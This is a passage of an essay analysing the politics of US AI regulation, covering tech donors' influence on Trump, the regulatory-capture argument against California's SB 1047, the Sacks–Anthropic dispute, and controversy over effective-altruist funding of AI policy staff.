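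Sam Altman of OpenAI disputed Marc Andreessen's account. He said he had been in meetings with the Biden administration and other companies but had heard nothing like a plan to confine AI to a few firms, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Altman was not a neutral witness, because OpenAI would presumably have been one of those firms. He may also have attended different meetings from Andreessen.

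The administration's public position was the opposite of what Andreessen described. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) commits the government to promoting competition and applying antitrust law to new industries. The Biden order only required developers of the largest models to report to the government, which does not prevent anyone from starting a company. Public documents cannot disprove a private remark, though, and an official might bluntly tell investors something the White House would not say publicly.

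Officials answered in general terms that did not settle what anyone had said in the room. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, replied to the broader criticism in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said the administration had been laying a foundation for technology that would arrive after it left office, and that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. Klein, whose complaint was almost the opposite of Andreessen's, was frustrated that officials who expected such an enormous change could say so little about what to do.

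Horowitz's account from July suggests how both Andreessen and Altman could have been honest. He said Biden's people believed they knew that startups would not be important and that only a few companies would be able to build big models. Many people in the industry shared that forecast, which was about cost. An investor in startups could easily hear it as a threat, especially from officials who also talked about regulation. This would explain the advice not to fund startups, but not the remark about classifying mathematics, for which the main evidence is Andreessen's word.

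Horowitz recalled Trump telling the two investors at dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win because a Chinese victory would be worse. Horowitz agreed, and said that government should regulate problems when they start to happen. He compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour and that nobody could control. He disagreed with the Biden administration mainly about whether to wait for problems before regulating. Waiting is a reasonable policy for harms that can be corrected after the first accident, but people who worry about catastrophic AI risk fear that the first accident may be too large to correct.

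### Musk and SB 1047

Musk's quarrel with Biden had little to do with AI. According to Fortune (2024), he complained that Biden's electric vehicle policy favoured companies with unionised workers over Tesla, and he resented the White House for excluding Tesla from a 2021 event. He had voted for Biden in 2020 but said in November 2023 that he could not see himself doing so again. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania.

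Musk's record on AI was quite different from Andreessen's. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. He started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. At a conference in March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, but said the likely benefits outweighed the danger.

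On 26 August, six weeks after endorsing Trump, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, the year's most prominent AI safety bill, which would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. He called it a tough decision that would upset some people, and said he had supported the regulation of AI for more than 20 years. Andreessen, another prominent technology supporter of Trump, opposed the bill, and seemed to Ball to oppose effectively any regulation of AI as a technology.

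Askonas told Lee that Musk's position could have been a principled stand or a clever way to hamper competitors in California while he built xAI in Texas. Musk was suing one rival, OpenAI, for allegedly betraying its founding purpose, and later asked a judge to stop it from becoming a fully for-profit business, according to Fortune (2024). One weakness of the tactical explanation is that basing xAI in Texas would not have exempted it from the bill. The bill's author, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, said it would apply to any developer that did business in California, wherever the company was based. Musk had also been warning about AI since long before he had an AI company to protect. Lee pointed out that Musk had wanted to stop Google from controlling AI when he helped to start OpenAI, so his concern about the technology had probably been mixed with rivalry with whoever led it from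 the beginning.

Musk's support for the bill shows that a prominent Trump supporter could back AI safety legislation in 2024 without being treated as disloyal. It does not seem to have hurt his standing with Trump, who after the election chose him to co-lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a project to cut federal spending. His support would probably have caused him more trouble if AI safety had already been firmly associated with Democrats.

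But Musk did little to present his own view of AI safety as a Republican one. His case for Trump was mostly about free speech, immigration and government waste, and he did not make AI safety a reason to vote Republican. His post on SB 1047 concerned a state bill, and Trump never took up the cause. The day after the election, Axios' *Young AI just got a ticket to run wild* described Musk as the leading advocate and funder of AI that puts "anti-woke" principles above limits on hate speech and misinformation. That position was consistent with the Republican platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas".

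Musk probably did more to obscure AI safety's partisan associations from people who followed AI policy than to weaken them among voters. In December, Lee still wondered whether Musk's closeness to Trump meant that part of the right took extinction risk seriously. Askonas doubted it. He predicted that Vance, if asked to name the greatest AI threats, would say China, then censorship, then the effects on the economy, and perhaps a few others before "AI safety". Anyone who took Musk's views on AI risk as the new administration's would have missed that the party had already committed to a position in writing and that Musk had not asked for any changes.

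### Did the donors cause the policy?

Trump made his pledge in Cedar Rapids on 2 December 2023, more than six months before Sacks's fundraiser. At the time, the partners of Andreessen Horowitz were giving money to Democrats who supported cryptocurrency, and the firm was about to announce that it would back "techno-optimist" candidates. Musk had not endorsed anyone. The donors might have lobbied Trump privately, but there is no public sign of it, and the reason he gave in Iowa was censorship, already a favourite subject of his. The pledge came before the donors backed Trump, so their donations do not explain it, and it may have helped to attract them. Horowitz read the platform's AI plank aloud on the podcast and said it sounded like a good plan.

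There is a better case that the donors influenced the plank's wording, since its complaint about innovation was more theirs than Trump's. Andreessen said on the podcast that he and Horowitz had dined with Trump ten days earlier. The episode appeared on 16 July and discussed the assassination attempt of 13 July, so the dinner probably took place between 3 and 6 July. The party's platform committee adopted the platform on 8 July, which makes influence plausible but does not prove it. Techdirt asserts that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. But in the passage it quotes, Andreessen says only that they had "discussed all these topics and confirmed all this", which could equally mean that Trump told them what his staff had already written.

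The donors' influence is much easier to see after the election. In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency, a combination that matched the complaints of the Little Tech investors. Sacks recruited Sriram Krishnan, who had left Andreessen Horowitz only that November, to advise the White House on AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence. Fortune (2025) credits the two men with producing the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Andreessen took no full-time post, but he said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with appointments and policy. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes that he later joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

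His firm reportedly kept its influence after the election. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg reports that Andreessen Horowitz helped to shape Trump's December 2025 order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws. A former White House official also told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any proposal concerning AI. That claim comes from one unnamed person and may be exaggerated, but it is consistent with the appointments. Trump had promised to repeal the Biden order before the technology donors joined his campaign, so the repeal did not depend on them. Their influence is much clearer in the policies that followed, especially the campaign against state AI laws.

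Askonas had expected the tech right to be strong inside the White House and weaker in the agencies and Congress, but by 2026 its position in the White House was changing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks had left his post for the same advisory council as Andreessen, and that Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on their work, including the push for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. But Citizen Digital's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* reports that Trump that same month set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models before their release, because of the security risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. Techdirt reports that the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models and had made OpenAI limit the release of another.

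These measures went further than the reporting rule that Andreessen and Horowitz had denounced in 2024, but Techdirt found no public sign that either man regretted supporting Trump. Their silence may mean that they cared more about access than policy, though the models had also become far more capable, and an adviser to the president has reasons not to criticise him. Trump had called AI "very scary" at dinner in 2024, so he could order safety reviews two years later without contradicting what he had told his donors.

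## The charge that AI safety rules serve large companies

When Andreessen accused the Biden administration of creating an "OPEC of AI", he was using an old economic argument that regulation often protects the firms it is supposed to restrain. In 2024 Republicans used the same argument against AI safety rules. With it, they could side with small companies against big ones and offer an explanation for why the heads of AI companies kept asking for regulation of their own products. The argument is fairly strong against a licensing system but much weaker against California's SB 1047.

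### Stigler's theory

The usual source for the idea of regulatory capture is the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can seek four things from government: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer barriers to cash, because newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Airlines have strong reason to lobby over licences, and voters tolerate such arrangements because few of them have reason to study the subject.

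Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and they consider his evidence thin. He found that states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed hardest with trains. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Stigler also neglected the possibility that a rule could serve both an industry and the public.

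Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's more modest version of Stigler's argument. In Peltzman's version, drug-testing requirements and the American banking reforms of 2010 may have made people safer, but large firms could bear the costs far more easily than small ones. Rules can have this effect without anyone planning it. Most of what is persuasive in the charge against AI safety rules comes from Peltzman's version, although politicians usually preferred Stigler's.

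### The Republican version

The argument about AI was that the heads of large laboratories warn of catastrophe and ask for rules, which alarmed legislators then write. Complying takes lawyers, tests and audits, which large companies can easily afford but startups can't, and which are especially awkward for anyone who gives a model away. On this view, the established companies therefore keep the market.

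The charge's first premise was true enough, since Altman had asked for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley warned of regulatory capture at the same hearing, but he concluded that victims should be able to sue AI companies. Most Republicans who took up the charge in 2024 concluded that Congress should regulate less.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the former senator Phil Gramm made an early version of the case in The Wall Street Journal on 25 March 2024. Cruz and Gramm (2024) contrasted Bill Clinton's light regulation of the early internet with Biden's AI order, and accused Biden of "special-interest rent-seeking", meaning the use of government to extract money or favours. The special interests they named were mostly unions and progressive groups. They mentioned AI companies only near the end, where they supposed that some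 established firms would go along with the left's demands in return for protection from competition.

Vance warned against overregulation at a Senate Commerce hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July, and he put more of the blame on the companies. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he was suspicious of chief executives, especially those already ahead in AI, who came to Congress to describe "terrible safety dangers" and demand quick action. His example of a real danger was chatbots that could help predators reach children. Axios (2024) reported that few senators attended the hearing, but four days later Trump named Vance as his running mate, which made Vance's opinion of AI regulation a signal to Republicans of where their party stood.

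Vance had put his question to Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for small software firms, who agreed with his concern about the incumbents. But in its written testimony, the association denied that a handful of firms dominated AI and opposed stopping companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google from expanding into new parts of the business.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, went further at the same hearing. He alleged an "unholy alliance" between the administration and big technology companies to crowd out competition, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, and added that Biden's AI policy might be a backdoor way to silence political opponents. Later that month, when the committee took up several AI bills, Cruz set out the whole argument in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.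 He said wealthy entrepreneurs exaggerated dangers that were "all theoretical", placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the new bureaucracy. He did not name the companies or the employees. He made an exception for narrow measures such as his own bill with Klobuchar against deepfake pornography.

### What SB 1047 would have cost a small firm

The argument depends on compliance costs, and the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows roughly who would have paid them. The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, that is, trained it further on new data, came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

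In a hypothetical example, a startup trains a small model for $5 million, a challenger has just raised enough to train one for $110 million, and a giant spends $1.1 billion. The challenger and the giant both exceed the threshold for operations. Both would have to write a safety protocol, protect against theft, be able to shut the model down, test it before release, undergo a yearly independent audit from 2026, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Complying would cost each of them $3.3 million a year, a figure invented for the example.

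| | Startup | Challenger | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $5 million | $110 million | $1.1 billion |
| Covered by SB 1047 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumed yearly compliance cost | None | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Compliance as a share of training cost | 0% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Largest civil penalty for a first harmful violation | None | $11 million | $110 million |

The bill would require nothing of the startup, even if it spent $2 million adapting a giant's model. The challenger has a grievance, because its compliance burden is ten times as heavy as the giant's. The real difference would probably be smaller, since a giant has more models to test and the penalties rise with the cost of training. But Peltzman's point still holds for companies just above the threshold. Politicians who spoke of small businesses and startups were describing firms that the bill did not cover.

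SB 1047's $100 million threshold also protected small firms from coming under the bill as computing got cheaper. If a training run of just over 10²⁶ operations costs $110 million and the price of computing then halves, the same run costs $55 million and the bill no longer covers it. Biden's order set its threshold only in operations, so cheaper computing would have brought smaller companies under its reporting rule until the Commerce Department changed the threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a California agency could have changed the bill's operations threshold starting in 2027, but only legislators could have lowered the $100 million figure.

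Large companies can gain from a rule in other ways, such as a clause exempting products already on the market. SB 1047 had little to exempt, since the committee's analysis described the models the bill covered as "not yet known to exist". The bill also created a board to approve changes to the thresholds. One of its nine seats was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster that startups could use, if the legislature later funded it.

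One change does look helpful to large developers. The June version required companies that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices and banned anti-competitive discrimination between customers. The final bill omitted these rules, which would have protected small firms that depend on a large developer's model. Their removal is better evidence of corporate influence than the safety duties that remained.

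The most serious objection concerned open models. A company that lets anyone download a model cannot recall the copies. The bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, but it also required reasonable care to stop altered copies from causing mass casualties or comparable disasters. A cautious lawyer might have advised the company to keep its largest models private. Startups that relied on free models would then have had to pay for access to another company's. The bill imposed no duty on these startups, but its thresholds could not spare them this indirect cost. But the American company with the most to lose from such a rule was Meta, an established company that gave away its large models.

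### Which companies opposed the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, which they should have supported if it had been designed to protect large incumbents. Google and Meta sent letters to the bill's author, Scott Wiener. OpenAI wrote to him in August 2024, arguing that rules on the safety of frontier models should come from the federal government. Andreessen's firm, which claimed to speak for Little Tech, therefore opposed the bill alongside the companies it accused of wanting to crush startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

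Anthropic, a laboratory founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, took a middle position. In July it declined to support the bill without amendments. It wanted legislators to remove a proposed state division for frontier models and limit the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and on 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI was a year old, endorsed the bill five days later.

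The bill's warmest supporters among leading AI companies were two of the youngest. Both could afford to comply, which might seem to support the charge, but their competitors Google, Meta and OpenAI had more to gain from a barrier and opposed the bill. Anthropic's amendments don't fit the charge well either. In the June version, the state division would have accredited auditors and charged fees, and from 2028 developers would have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a covered model. This was the part of the bill most like the airline licences Stigler described, so a company trying to keep rivals out would have wanted to keep it.

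A defender of the charge can plausibly reply that OpenAI might welcome a federal licence and still oppose a state law. A licence tends to protect whoever gets one first, whereas SB 1047 exposed companies to lawsuits by the state's attorney general, and the richest companies make the most attractive defendants. Reed told senators that under a licensing regime "you end up with three, four, maybe five competitors". His warning applied to the agency Altman had requested and to Romney and Moran's plan. It applied less to SB 1047 or Biden's order, because neither required companies to get government permission before releasing a model.

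### Why it became a Republican argument

Critics on the left also thought that AI companies were shaping regulation for their own benefit. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified at the hearing where Vance spoke. *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies at Senate Hearing* records her warning of a transition "from surveillance monopolies to AI monopolies". She told Klobuchar that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that public bodies should set the tests. Vance held similar views on monopoly. Roll Call's *Once a tech investor, Vance is now Big Tech critic* (2024) reports that in February he called Lina Khan the best person in the Biden administration, at an antitrust event that also featured the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren as a speaker.

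Coglianese observed in ProMarket that politicians at both ends of the spectrum deplore regulatory capture but see it "through different lenses". People on the left who think a company has captured a regulator usually want a stronger regulator that is harder to influence, while those on the right tend to want to take away the power that made it worth capturing. Kak and Vance could agree that the incumbents had too much influence and still disagree about almost every bill.

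Circumstances in 2024 favoured the Republican version of the charge. Biden was president, so attacking captured regulators also meant attacking him, and Democrats who shared the suspicion had to criticise their own administration. The charge also gave a populist justification to a policy that investors wanted for other reasons. 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled With Trump's Vice President Pick JD Vance* reports that "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, seized on Vance's claim that big companies promoted regulation for their own benefit. Schmitt connected the charge to censorship, which Republican voters already cared about.

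Some conservatives kept the antitrust part of the argument. The Blaze's *JD Vance's populist plans to break up Big Tech monopolies* used Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints on behalf of startups to argue for breaking up Big Tech companies as well as cutting regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz had no plan to break up large companies and wanted them to be free to buy startups. A politician who accepted all of Vance's argument would have supported both fewer AI rules and more antitrust cases, while the tech right mainly wanted fewer rules.

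### Sacks and Anthropic

Republicans kept making the charge after Trump's victory, even though they now ran the agencies that companies might try to capture. On 14 October 2025 Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going (Dave Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

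Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei issued a rebuttal a week later, aligning himself with Vance. Amodei said harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, also defended the company, but his support was unlikely to persuade many Republicans that the dispute was not partisan.

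Anthropic's best evidence that it was not trying to burden startups was its support for *California SB 53* (2025). The law deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A challenger with a $110 million model and few customers would be exempt from those duties, so it would have had much less to object to in SB 53 than in SB 1047.

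Sacks's accusation also went further than Vance's. Vance said rules written under pressure from incumbents would end up helping them, which could be true even if every executive who warned about AI was sincere. Sacks said Anthropic was spreading fear to get such rules. To show that, he would have needed evidence that the company disbelieved its own warnings, or that it had lobbied for provisions that hurt rivals without making anyone safer. He gave no evidence of either in his post, and Anthropic's efforts to remove the state division from SB 1047 are evidence against his claim.

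People who sincerely fear AI may still prefer the rules that their own company can most easily follow, and they may misjudge how much those rules burden everyone else. Their motives also don't show whether the danger is real. A drug company may profit from strict testing, but untested drugs still kill people. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had his own interests, since his industry does better when startups face fewer rules.

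His accusation probably influenced Republicans more by signaling their party's position than by its reasoning. In April 2024, Romney and Moran could warn about AI and biological weapons as a matter of national security. After the president's adviser called Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering, a Republican who repeated them could expect someone in his own party to ask whether he was lobbying for the company.

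## Effective altruist funding as a political liability

Many Republicans said AI companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. To explain why so many researchers and congressional aides wanted it too, some critics pointed to who paid them. Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through a foundation then called Open Philanthropy. The foundation was close to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to the causes it judges most beneficial, including AI risk. Moskovitz was also a major Democratic donor. In 2016 he said he was giving $20 million to help defeat Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

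One billionaire's money helped AI risk get a hearing in both parties. It also let opponents describe almost anyone who raised the subject as part of his network.

### Where the money went

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The nonprofit trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Horizon funds the fellows' salaries, and many later get permanent jobs in government.

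By October 2023 three of the four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums (Heinrich, Rounds and Young) each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported these placements and others at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. It also listed Open Philanthropy's larger grants:

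| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, for research on AI risk | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for research on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

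RAND is one of the country's oldest think tanks, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both of its grants. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. In September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A critic could therefore link an AI company to a Senate office, although the links were an investment, a marriage, a grant and a fellowship, which are very different kinds of connection.

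### Politico's series

Brendan Bordelon of Politico traced that connection in his article of 13 October 2023 and in several more over the following months. Effective altruism was already in disrepute because of Sam Bankman-Fried, once its public face. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, had collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Politico introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", so many people in Washington probably first heard of it in connection with a scandal.

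Besides the grants and placements, Bordelon documented an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in Biden's White House. Alstott attached a plan for licensing advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff "of both parties", and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was not yet final. In December Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped to draft the Biden order, including its reporting requirements for powerful models. His sources were an AI researcher and a recording of a RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*.

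RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But in October 2023 he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" a "key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both statements could be true if others at RAND did the work.

Politico suggested that the network was drawing Congress away from the harms of existing AI systems, to the advantage of the leading companies. This was an inference, based mostly on critics' opinions, and the public record supports it only partly. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow, and his plan with Hawley included the licensing that critics feared, but the harms listed in the plan were existing ones. The advice to Congress also did not clearly favor Anthropic. Matheny recommended licensing, while Jack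 Clark of Anthropic had said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Bordelon was unsure about the motives behind the funding. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, he told Schreckinger (2023) that even critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the danger, though he called deliberate distraction an easy explanation for the money. He also said the funding made it hard to find experts in Washington who would go on the record criticising the focus on existential risk.

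Most of the critics he quoted did not want lighter regulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. Supporters of AI regulation had been arguing about which harms to address first, and its opponents could now use the critics' complaints.

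### The NIST grants and Paul Christiano

The complaint was still bipartisan on 14 December 2023, when six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about how it planned to award research money. NIST was then setting up the US AI Safety Institute. The signers included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, 2023).

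The letter's signers criticised NIST for lacking transparency and not announcing a competitive process, and said outside groups' safety research often lacked openness. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND. The signers also pointed to "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define or measure AI safety, according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. These were reasonable demands of any agency about to award grants in a young field, and someone who believed the risks were real could also make them.

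The following month two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million for the new institute, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported. Three of them, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, were the senators with Horizon fellows. The three had spent months running forums on AI and might well have asked for the money without the fellows, though a suspicious reader could see the network's influence in the request. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

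The institute's choice of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety caused a more personal dispute. Christiano had run the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, meaning making them do what people intend. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* claimed that employees were outraged and feared that his association with effective altruism, and with its concern for the very long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work the Biden order required on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

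The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat cited two anonymous sources, and an Ars Technica report in April, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, treated the staff opposition as a rumour. Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. VentureBeat's sources had worried that he believed too much in AI risk. Cruz later objected to his former job at OpenAI, suspecting him of being too close to the industry.

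### Cruz's letters

Cruz turned these complaints into a Republican case against the Biden order. On 1 July 2024, a week before the party approved its platform, he asked Raimondo for details of the outside staff working on AI at the Commerce Department. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's October article and a New York Post story about effective altruists in the White House. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities and nonprofits can lend employees to federal agencies and keep paying them. Cruz said Moskovitz was paying fellows this way at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded that large AI companies were "in effect" influencing Biden's policy from the inside.

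Cruz had some reason to ask, because agencies do not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office. But Moskovitz's foundation was not an AI company, and taxpayers covered the salary in at least one case. Records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that when Ben Buchanan, later Biden's AI adviser, moved from CSET to the White House, Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed the university every month. Cruz's own committee, then under a Democratic majority, had also taken a Horizon fellow and later hired the fellow full-time.

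By September, Cruz had added an accusation of censorship. In a letter to Matheny, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he incorrectly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He said NIST's guidance would contain "woke AI 'safety' standards" and that leaders of the organisations involved were funding Harris's campaign. RAND had held federal contracts for research on misinformation, and one of its papers had discussed rules on content moderation for AI platforms. But the reporting rule that its staff reportedly helped to draft had little to do with speech.

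Cruz also noted that the Biden order included all six recommendations that Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate panel the previous autumn. This overlap is good evidence of influence but not of secrecy, because the testimony was public. Romney, a Republican, said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

On 21 November, after Trump had won, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The centre was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz cited the centre's comments on American policy, its staff's lobbying in Washington, its mostly foreign directors and its research with the institute. He did not mention effective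 altruism or the centre's donors. The centre told Reuters that it knew of his request.

Cruz's legal argument was muddled. The act requires people who work in the United States for a foreign principal to register, but Cruz called the centre a foreign principal and then said that the centre itself should register. To show that it was an agent, he needed evidence that it acted for somebody else, such as the British government, and jointly holding a conference does not prove that. The letter worked better as a signal to his party. Cruz told Republicans that academics who warned of severe risks from AI meant disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and that their real aim was to control information. The conference, however, was about safety frameworks for the most advanced models.

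### What the records support

The charge of secrecy is mostly wrong about the grants, since Cruz found those to RAND on Open Philanthropy's own website. It is partly right about the fellowships. Horizon listed its fellows publicly, but Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon after the first grant, and Horizon did not say what share of its budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Both said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and ethics official, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

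Moskovitz's own politics are clear. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* lists Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which favours alternatives to prison. The foundation said it had stopped making such grants in 2021. The grants were unrelated to AI, but a Republican deciding whether to trust the foundation's advice on AI could reasonably have considered them.

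Effective altruist funding helped pay for staff who worked for both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also recruited fellows. This count weakens the claim that the fellowship was a Democratic operation. A critic could reply that it is better evidence of bipartisan access than of neutrality, because anyone trying to influence Congress would want people on both sides. Donors who worried about AI also included Musk, the largest donor to Trump's campaign, although his money did not pay for these groups.

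The unusual beliefs that opponents pointed to were real. Many effective altruists count the interests of people who may live far in the future, and some try to compare the suffering of animals with that of humans. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, emphasizes figures from the research group Rethink Priorities that equate the "moral weight" of 32 shrimps with that of one person, but concedes that the group did not present them as absolute values. But a person need not share these beliefs to want the government to know whether a model can help make a biological weapon, as Romney and Moran's plan showed.

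Safety groups replied that industry did the same things on a larger scale. This is true of lobbying in general. According to Fortune (2023), the biggest technology companies had lobbied more than ever the year before. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that by 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were all resisting strict rules on advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once said AI "freaked" him out, was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down.

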